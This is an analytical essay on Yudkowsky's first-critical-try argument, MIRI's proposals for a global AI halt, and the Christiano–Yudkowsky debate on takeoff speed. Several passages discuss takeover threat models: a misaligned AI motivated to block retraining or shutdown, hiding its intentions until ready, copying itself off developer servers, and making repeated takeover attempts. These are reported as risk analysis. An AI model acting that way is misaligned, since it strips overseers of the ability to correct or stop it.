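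Yudkowsky argues that a repair mechanism protects only against faults that leave the mechanism itself intact. He compares it to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. With AI, developers would make repairs by retraining a system or shutting it down. The Viking update cut off the means of repair by accident, but a misaligned AI would have a motive to do so.

The Mars Observer illustrates the problem of novelty. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced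 an eleven-month leak without gravity. Yudkowsky grants that the mission would have failed much sooner without NASA's knowledge and testing.

This case comes closest of the three to the premise that tests differ from the real thing. Yudkowsky thinks the step from harmless AI to superintelligence is far bigger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space, and that people understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probe. He doesn't measure either step, and he dismisses the opposite view as too stupid to say aloud. That won't persuade anyone who thinks the step will be small because weaker AIs will closely resemble the dangerous one.

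The Maginot Line illustrates ruin, a term from gambling, where someone who has lost all their money cannot place another bet. France started building these border fortifications in 1929 and left gaps where an attack seemed unlikely to succeed. Its commanders expected that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. They disregarded war games that suggested otherwise. In May 1940 the German army got through quickly, with aircraft protecting it from French bombers. France fell, and the French could not go back to 1929 and extend the line.

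Yudkowsky also uses the war to answer the objection that there will be many small chances to learn. He argues that an activity can allow many recoverable mistakes and still fail permanently as a whole. A French platoon could lose a skirmish without France losing the war, but France had only one war to win. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times before its investors run out of money, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business.

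### Corrections from readers

Readers corrected some of the essay's history. One, drawing on the historian Bret Devereaux, argued that the Maginot Line worked as intended. The French wanted to avoid another long war of attrition, so they built the line to push the Germans into a single great battle in Belgium. They lost that battle, having underestimated both the German army and how much Germany wanted from France. Yudkowsky replied that the disregarded war games had revealed the mistake that lost the war, and the reader agreed that the essay's main points still held.

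Another reader corrected Yudkowsky's passing remark that the engineers of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor had a proper theory of why it should not explode. According to the reader, at least two people had described in classified reports how a reactor of this type could explode under the conditions that later occurred. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so they used the manuals to forbid operators from going near those conditions. But the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow this rule, and a computer in another building had to calculate it.

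In both cases, somebody foresaw the failure and those in charge did not act on the warning. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that people can't foresee how a first try at something new will fail, and may be better evidence about how institutions behave. A halt might give researchers time to work out what to warn about, but governments and companies would still have to act on the warnings.

A stronger objection is that Germany's invasion was also a one-shot plan, and it worked. Both sides in a war get one try, and one of them often wins, so having only one try is little evidence about the odds. The commenter who raised this thought the odds depend on how hard the task is and how much the real situation differs from the tests. He agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment is very hard, but noted that the essay gives little support for that claim. Space missions also suggest that first tries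 sometimes succeed. A former aerospace engineer reported that until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (small, fairly simple satellites) never made contact or went silent within days of launch, while the other half worked. The same engineer, though, estimated that a well-funded but careless team would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on its first attempt.

Another reader asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try. If so, its first attempt might well fail, for the same reasons Yudkowsky expects humans to fail. One reply compared a superintelligence facing humanity to an adult playing chess against a baby, where the adult doesn't need a second game to win. The reader answered that chess has fixed rules, whereas human society is hard to predict, and that the first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data from earlier attempts. This is a good answer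 for an AI only somewhat more capable than people, but it becomes weaker as the gap in ability grows.

Another reply was that AI and humanity are not in symmetrical positions. An AI whose first plan fails unnoticed can try another, and so can later AIs. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 65%. Humanity has to survive every attempt, and one that failed to put an AI in charge might still kill everyone, for instance with an engineered virus. But people who detect a failed attempt can learn from it and defend themselves better. The reader who asked the question worried about a middle case, in which a series of clumsy failures persuades people that AI takeover is not a serious threat while later AIs learn from the mistakes.

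One commenter asked whether the label "first critical try" adds anything, since extinction is always irreversible. The most useful answer separates a critical try from a time limit. If an asteroid is on its way and there is time to launch two missions, the people planning the second can learn from the failure of the first. Turning on a superintelligence is different because the attempt itself may prevent any further attempt. Another reader objected that a ban on AI would also have to work the first time, because companies that had stopped might be unable to catch up with less careful states that had not. That is a real drawback of a failed ban, but people would still face the first critical try, perhaps in a worse position, whereas failing the try would leave nobody able to do anything about it.

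### Where speed could enter

None of the five premises is about the speed of takeoff. They could all be true even if AI took thirty years to go from human level to far beyond it, as long as some set of AIs became able to overpower humanity along the way. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Mars Observer, which NASA lost even though it travelled to Mars gradually.

Yudkowsky's early chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, did connect the two ideas. A comment under the chapter quotes his opinion that sharp jumps in intelligence "constitute the dominant probability". He inferred from the possibility of such jumps that a safety method must not rely on programmers being able to monitor an AI, rewrite it against its will, or threaten it with force. He assumed large jumps partly out of caution. He wrote that if slow improvement were the cautious assumption,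 he would want a plan that still worked when an AI stayed near human level for years.

The later version claims that failure cannot be undone, and speed can affect whether that is true, because people's ability to reverse a failure depends on how fast it unfolds compared with how fast they respond. One commenter described all three historical cases this way, using control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. The Viking engineers had lost their only means of correction, the Mars Observer had no sensor that could detect the vapour, and the French misjudged both the speed of the German advance and their own. Another commenter suggested that an AI takeoff might be slow enough for governments to ban the training of new frontier models partway through a disaster. If they could still do that, the critical point would not yet have come, so a slower takeoff could give people more chances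 to stop before reaching it.

Takeoff speed matters at least as much for the premise about poor understanding. That premise depends on how well people will understand AI when a dangerous system arrives, and a long takeoff would give them more time to study systems close to it. In a debate about MIRI's case in the comments under *The Problem*, one person argued that three years of work on near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. Someone replied that nobody can model that period with much confidence. Smaller steps between systems would also make the last tests more like the real situation, although only the dangerous AI would be able to take over.

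Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion to contain several critical tries, because each generation of AI would build the next and any generation might turn out misaligned. He guessed that a single try would have about a one-in-three chance of failing if people were only as optimistic as they usually are about their own projects. With those odds, at least one of two independent tries would fail 56% of the time. He thought competition would make each try riskier, and compared trying under that pressure to driving across a city at 80 miles an hour when 30 would be hard enough. He thought a company on the brink of an intelligence explosion might pause for a month of extra tests but not for a year.

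## What do MIRI's halt proposals ask for, and why?

MIRI asks governments to stop all AI developers at the same time, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on has little reason to stop for long, even if its own staff are worried. MIRI's staff have made this request since March 2023 in a magazine article, a strategy statement, a research agenda, a book, a draft treaty and an essay. The six documents share this aim but differ on how soon to stop and how much computing power people could keep. None of their arguments for a halt depends on hard takeoff, though fast AI progress supports some of the specific terms.

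### An indefinite moratorium

On 29 March 2023, the day of the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed it. He thought six months was better than nothing but far too short. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over time because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power. Yudkowsky was tempted to exempt systems that only solve problems in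 biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky's proposal for enforcement drew the most controversy. He wanted members of the agreement to be willing to destroy a large GPU cluster in a non-member country by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, he explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He granted that treaties usually bind only the states that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

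The article relies mostly on the first-try argument. Yudkowsky wrote that getting anything right on "the first really critical try" is an extraordinary demand in science and engineering. He added that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, since nobody can calculate in advance what will happen at each level of ability. That is a reason to stop large training runs in general instead of waiting for a dangerous one. He also compared a hostile superhuman AI to a civilisation thinking millions of times faster than people, but this describes the finished AI, not how quickly developers would reach it.

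The first-try argument implies that people should wait until they are ready, but it doesn't establish how long that will take. The demand for an indefinite moratorium also depends on Yudkowsky's guess that getting ready will take thirty years or more, for which he gave no calculation. If three years of work were enough, a long fixed-term pause might be sufficient.

### A new strategy for MIRI

MIRI took up the same goal in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It wanted the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems drastically better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Governments were not ready to agree to that, so MIRI also proposed a fallback it called an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if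 policymakers later decided to.

MIRI's main reason was that it no longer expected alignment research to finish in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying system with few new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, and Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. MIRI still called its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

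This reasoning depends on when dangerous AI arrives and very little on whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. If alignment needs thirty years of work and dangerous AI arrives in nine, the work will not be finished in time, even if capability rises smoothly. A critic could reply that the work would go much faster once researchers had near-human systems to study, in which case it would matter how gradually capability rises.

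MIRI also worried about how a halt would end, because regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. Soares suggested that researchers could avoid the problem by enhancing human intelligence instead, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers. He and Yudkowsky thought that smarter people should then work out alignment. Their colleagues differed in how hopeful they were about this plan. One reader of the update objected that brain copies were many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. Another feared that even a kind person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might accidentally destroy everyone else.

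In a footnote, one staff member disagreed with MIRI's turn towards public persuasion. They thought MIRI could contribute more through technical research that persuaded government advisers and laboratory leaders, and did not expect much regulation within one to three years. MIRI went ahead anyway, and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* it wrote of putting the brakes on frontier AI "for a very long time". In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

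### The off switch and its alternatives

The off switch became the main request in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher published their research agenda for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They favour a halt, but reasoned that governments that don't fear extinction might still want the ability to stop AI development. A government might need that ability if, for example, terrorists used AI to design a biological weapon or an AI copied itself out of its developer's computers.

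They described how a halt might unfold after such an emergency. Governments would first deal with the immediate danger, then impose a pause of months to years while they set up a longer moratorium. If American companies had a large enough lead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate. If the lead were small, the United States would need China to stop too.

Barnett and Scher compared this path with three others. In a US national project, the American government would race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development everywhere else. Under a light-touch approach, private companies would keep developing AI with little regulation. Under a threat of sabotage, the great powers would keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that got too far ahead. The table gives their ratings of four risks on each path. Lock-in means that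 harmful values or a dictatorship becomes permanent.

| Path | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and the first column largely follows from their assumption that alignment is hard. They think it makes little difference whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first, because it would probably be misaligned either way. Someone who expects developers to solve alignment along the way would rate the national project as much safer. The rating for the halt also assumes that the halt works, and the authors list its political and technical feasibility among the points where readers may disagree.

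Takeoff speed matters more here than in MIRI's earlier texts. Barnett and Scher assume that takeoff will last less than a decade, and say their plans would change if that were wrong. Speed affects whether sabotage can keep the peace, because each country must be able to detect and disrupt a rival's project before it gains a decisive advantage. It also affects when to use the off switch, since false alarms would be harmful and acting too late would be fatal. Their main reason for a halt, though, is that alignment may take decades and nobody yet knows what all the technical problems are.

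### The eight-chip limit

Yudkowsky and Soares concluded in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should not let anyone try to build superintelligence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* (2025), took the central reason to be that a solution has to work on the first try. The task also resembles others at which engineers often fail, because it combines fast processes with narrow margins for error. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion, though he would say only that everyone would "probably" die if someone built it. He pointed out that the conclusion does not show that any particular policy would help, and he thought a pause by one country alone would not.

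The book suggests international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. These are specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that cost about $30,000 each and run in data centres. An answer to readers on the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, admits that something would be lost. It defends the number by arguing that if the limit is too low, a few people lose the chance to work on interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies.

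That argument rests on uncertainty and needs no view about how fast AI will improve. It can't justify a limit of eight chips by itself, since the same comparison would favour a limit of one. The choice of eight must also rest on a judgement about which clusters are clearly safe. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the website, revises that judgement, doubling the limit to sixteen and describing this as probably still safe for some time.

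*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on the website, argues that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping all AI research and development.

The same page explains why they think governments could enforce this. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips and use as much power as a small city, so satellites can find them. Hiding one in a mountain would be hard. The generators in the American military bunker at Cheyenne Mountain could probably power about 10,000 chips, using roughly one tanker of diesel a day, so a site with 200,000 chips would need about twenty tankers a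 day.

If this is right, a halt avoids the enforcement problem in the 2008 picture of hard takeoff, where a small team with ordinary computers might build an advanced AI. But that is true only while training one takes a vast number of chips. MIRI expects better algorithms to reduce that number, which is one reason it wants to act soon.

The website's treaty also advises governments not to start with smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping, on the grounds that the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time. But Barnett and Scher had mainly asked for that option to be kept open. MIRI's staff evidently disagree about whether to ask for what they think is necessary or for what governments might accept first.

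### How the draft agreement would work

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 contains MIRI's most detailed terms. The website's treaty had proposed a council of fifteen states that would decide most matters by majority vote. The new draft starts with a council of the United States and China, whose decisions must be unanimous. Other countries would join the agreement over time, and the council could expand. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and update the rules.

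The main limits are in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that may have decimal places. The limits apply to the total number of steps in a training run, however long it takes. The table shows the rules in MIRI's summary, with the time that sixteen H100 chips would need to reach each limit at their combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

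| Limit | Rule | Time for sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model above this | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all above this | 2 years |

The last column shows how the limit on clusters supports the limits on training. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000, into a monitored facility. Someone with a smaller cluster would need at least two years to exceed the main training limit, and four if the chips ran at half their peak speed. But they could exceed the lower limit unnoticed in a week or two.

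DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) are already over the main limit. Developers could train them further, but for R1 they could use no more than about a fortieth of the computing used to train it originally.

To train a model in the monitored range, a developer would submit its code, data and estimated FLOP to the technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The body could examine the model during training and pause the run if the results were alarming. It could also permit specialised runs, for instance in medicine.

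Governments would have to find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Factories that make these chips would operate under supervision or close. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could later reduce the need for inspections.

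The agreement would also ban research on methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on techniques that would defeat the monitoring, such as spreading a training run across many small sites. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them.

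Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, in an emergency or as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities. An attacking state would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit other damage and stop once the project stopped. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in 2023, but without the legal procedure. A member could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence.

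The agreement has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough, so they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten. Unlike the treaty on the book's website, this draft includes a plan to build up in stages, starting with pledges and domestic chip tracking.

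### Why the agreement asks for so much

Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they make little attempt to prove it and argue mainly from a probability of catastrophe that many other experts accept. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

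A reader can accept this without sharing MIRI's much higher estimate of the danger. But the 10% figure shows only that governments should be willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk. Suppose strict licensing of AI companies would cut it from 10% to 3%, and a halt would cut it to 2%. A halt would then be the better choice only if one percentage point were worth decades of lost benefits. Supporters of a halt therefore also need reasons to think that less restrictive plans would leave most of the danger in place, and Scher and colleagues devote a section to those reasons.

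MIRI's proposals argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop a dangerous capability. Automated AI research, which they call an accelerating factor, makes waiting riskier still. They cite forecasters whose median dates for it fall between 2028 and 2033. Once AI research is automated, AI might become far superhuman within months or a few years. Inspection would also be harder, because a model that could do AI research would be dangerous to run as well as to train, and controlling how people run models requires more intrusive monitoring. A fast takeoff is therefore a reason to stop early, but it isn't the basis for the 10% figure.

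Scher and colleagues would restrict research because a limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes about 2.4 × 10^26. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. They worry most about such jumps, since steady improvement would give plenty of warning that the limits were failing. They also fear that a wholly different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Abrupt progress matters more to the research ban than to any other part of their case, although they think steady progress would also justify a ban.

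Some AI companies hope to use AI to do the alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But they warn that the first systems able to help might be misaligned, and that systems clever enough to solve the hardest problems would be more dangerous to build. They also doubt that better defences would be enough, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop.

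The proposals also explain why the halt must cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

MIRI's weakest reply is to the objection about authoritarian abuse. It admits that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but thinks the present course is worse because an aligned superintelligence might put one to ten people in control of everything. However, MIRI also thinks that anyone is unlikely to align a superintelligence on the present course. By its own account, most of the danger that the proposed agreement prevents is extinction, so people would have to weigh the new government powers against that risk.

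Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the agreement lets countries keep their existing chips, a country that broke the rules could move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI they already use.

### Lawful force

On 13 April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that attacks on people or companies cannot stop AI, because others would take over their work and buy the same chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he wrote, would delay everyone's death a little rather than save 5% of the people. He argued that a ban in one country would also fail, because a superintelligence built elsewhere would be just as deadly.

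He called for a law against making general AI any more capable, and referred readers to MIRI's draft treaty for the details. In brief, he proposed that states gather all the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He also still supported airstrikes as a last resort. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, he would have the great powers warn it first and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. To critics who think a ban would require a world dictatorship, he replied that people once thought controlling nuclear weapons would require one too, but states had greatly slowed their spread without it.

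Yudkowsky's reasons had hardly changed since 2023. He repeated the first-try argument, adding that a superhuman AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act. Since nobody knows how much further development can safely go, he wanted governments to set a conservative limit. He said superintelligence might come from a cascade of AIs improving their successors or directly from research breakthroughs, and his argument works in either case.

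## Why did many researchers come to expect continuous takeoff?

MIRI's proposals leave open whether AI will surpass human ability suddenly or gradually. Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for gradual progress in *Takeoff Speeds*, a February 2018 essay on his blog. Like Yudkowsky, he expected AI to become powerful enough to transform the world, and he thought they disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. Christiano expected weaker AI to have already changed the economy enormously. He thought believers in fast takeoff imagined that the world would still look much as it did in 2018 when somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

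### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build. He argued that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

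He also argued that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed it. The earlier investor would have made absurd profits for six months, so it is hard to see why everyone would have passed up the chance.

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4%, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

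The test measures the economy, though, so AI could improve smoothly and still fail it. A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* models total output as the sum of what humans produce and what AIs that can replace them produce. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1% as much as humans, so total output nearly doubled over those four years. Ordinary economic growth supplies the rest, and the prediction narrowly comes true. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. In the four years before, AI has added only about 12% to total output, so the prediction fails even though AI output grew smoothly.

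Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had used in 2008. If the AI just before the decisive one resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and the next step would look like a leap. Christiano replied that evolution selected for the survival and reproduction of individuals, not for skill at science or technology, and that human civilisation was close to a side effect. He argued that a quantity can change abruptly when nobody is optimising it, but AI developers will be optimising for usefulness at every stage. They would therefore make the AI before the decisive one as useful as they could, and it would be very different from a chimpanzee.

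Yudkowsky answered Christiano's argument in September 2021, in a written exchange that MIRI (2021) published that November. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, it got from chimpanzees to humans with a fairly small number of genetic changes. He concluded that there are designs for minds in which a small addition produces a much wider range of abilities, and that AI researchers might come across one. I think both arguments hold up. Christiano shows that the leap to humans is weak evidence about what engineers will experience, but he doesn't show that they will never find a similar addition.

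Yudkowsky's more damaging objection was that a slightly worse version of an AI may come only shortly before the better one. Returning to his 2008 comparison with a nuclear pile, he wrote that a pile that could almost sustain its own reaction existed before the first one that could, but only about an hour before. He accepted that AI might be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, as Christiano had argued, but saw no reason why the mediocre stage should last five years rather than five days.

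Christiano answered that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. Progress would then have a doubling time of around a year, and he saw no reason to expect that AI would contribute nothing until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then doubling the field's speed again after six months and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, the takeoff would be continuous but would still be over within a year of the first doubling.

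### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, investigated how often technologies make sudden leaps. It covered 37 technological trends, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), and measured each leap by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. If a record had been rising by two units a year and a new machine beat it by a hundred, the leap would be worth fifty years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events worth more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less clear-cut.

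The 37 trends were far from a random sample, so the ten events found in them are not good evidence that large leaps are fairly common. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. Many came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), who naturally named inventions that had struck them as sudden.

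A LessWrong post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tries to correct for this with a separate list of 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If a closer look confirmed a third of those, four technologies in 50, or 8%, would have had a leap of the size AI Impacts was looking for. The post suggests even 8% may be too high. The figure depends on the guess of a third, but it supports Christiano's view that large leaps are unusual, without making one in AI wildly improbable.

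Measuring leaps in years of progress can also mislead. If a technology improves by 0.1% a year, a leap equal to a century of progress is an improvement of about 10%, which might change nothing important. AI improves much faster than most of the technologies in the study, so a leap equal to only two or three years of progress could matter more than some of the ten leaps.

Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents for a takeoff that would fail Christiano's test, with the test's time intervals lengthened to fit slower economies. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo did not count this as a true precedent, because output had doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen. The later doubling therefore looks more like a recovery than the start of something new.

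### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected to see

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the 2021 exchange as a successor to the Hanson debate, as did Yudkowsky. He thought AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts protein shapes, had proved him right against Hanson and had been even more abrupt than he expected. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right, and asked him to predict what would happen next.

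Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field and pass slowly through the range of human ability. Coding assistants would start out poor, improve in small steps, and greatly speed up programming before anything catastrophic happened. He guessed that OpenAI's Codex, then a new coding model, might soon earn up to $10 million a year, and that its income might then double annually. He also expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research well before AI could take over the world.

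Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if it had taken a massive leap in two years. His confident predictions were about the end of the process. He mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep most AI out of most industries, however good it became. For example, AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but companies would still wait years for permission to sell it.

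They also disagreed about where the decisive system would come from. Christiano thought that a small team could leap ahead only in a neglected field. In his view, AlphaGo leapt ahead because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and a team could not do the same in an industry that had already invested trillions. He granted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that many inventions begin as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, so a trillion-dollar AI industry might be investing in approaches slightly different from the one that mattered.

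This left them with little to bet on, and a pessimist who won a bet on the end of the world could not collect. Christiano wanted to measure progress by income, because it covers every kind of AI, but Yudkowsky thought regulation would hide the progress that mattered. They also could not agree on what counted as evidence. In November, Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames, falsified Christiano's view if the report was true.

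Yudkowsky named some things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including any four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ended and a single AI model that cost $10 trillion to train. Christiano did not expect such a model either, at least until people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. Yudkowsky also said several times that everyone would still die even if Christiano was right about the economy, so for him the dispute over takeoff was about what the world would look like before then.

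### The olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question that would be settled soon. In November 2021 they estimated the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano first said 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano kept 4% as his estimate for a harder feat, solving the most difficult problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

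Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and explained how an AI winning gold would change his views. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a win would suggest that progress depends on how much effort people put into a problem rather than on gradual increases in model size. He would also give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, doubling the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster, because Yudkowsky had thought a win twice as likely as he had. If no AI won gold, the odds would move towards Christiano by only about a tenth. One reader thought that doubling the odds was far too much for a question neither man had thought much about. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

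Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when two of its systems together solved four problems and scored 28 points. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days. In July 2025 an advanced version of the company's Gemini model solved five problems, working in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session. The olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs at 35 points, enough for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI announced the same score, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

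Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Other people did better. A public prediction market on much the same question stood at 58% before one reader of Christiano's post bet it down to 40%. Another reader thought that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. Many of those people presumably had no view about takeoff, so a good forecast of the medal needn't reflect a good theory of takeoff.

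The medal is also poor evidence of a leap in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from the US team's coach. The five problems the AIs solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. DeepMind's 2024 system had already solved a problem rated 40, and a Gemini model available before the contest could solve the one rated 25 given several attempts. The advance was in reliability, because the new models had only one submission and made no logical errors in five proofs. With an easier sixth problem or harder earlier ones, the contest might have revealed more.

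Christiano's 4% forecast fared better. Under the rule he had fixed for choosing the hardest problem, it was the third problem in 2024 and the sixth in 2025, and the AIs solved neither. This counts slightly in his favor, although the same contests count against him on another measure.

One LessWrong commenter argued afterwards that an existing trend had predicted the gold medal. OpenAI's o3 model could complete software tasks that take a person 20 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The commenter assumed nine months of further progress in the laboratories and a doubling every three months, which gave 160 minutes, well above the 90 that contestants have for each problem. But the commenter had shortened the doubling time from four months to three, arguing that mathematics is easier to check. A doubling time of four months gives 95 minutes, which is barely enough. Someone objected that such fits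 are easy to make after the event.

Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote solved all six problems in July 2026, the first perfect score by an AI. The best AI scores over three years were therefore 28, 35 and 42. The scores rose evenly, but the problems change every year and the maximum score is 42, so the contest couldn't have measured a leap beyond that level.

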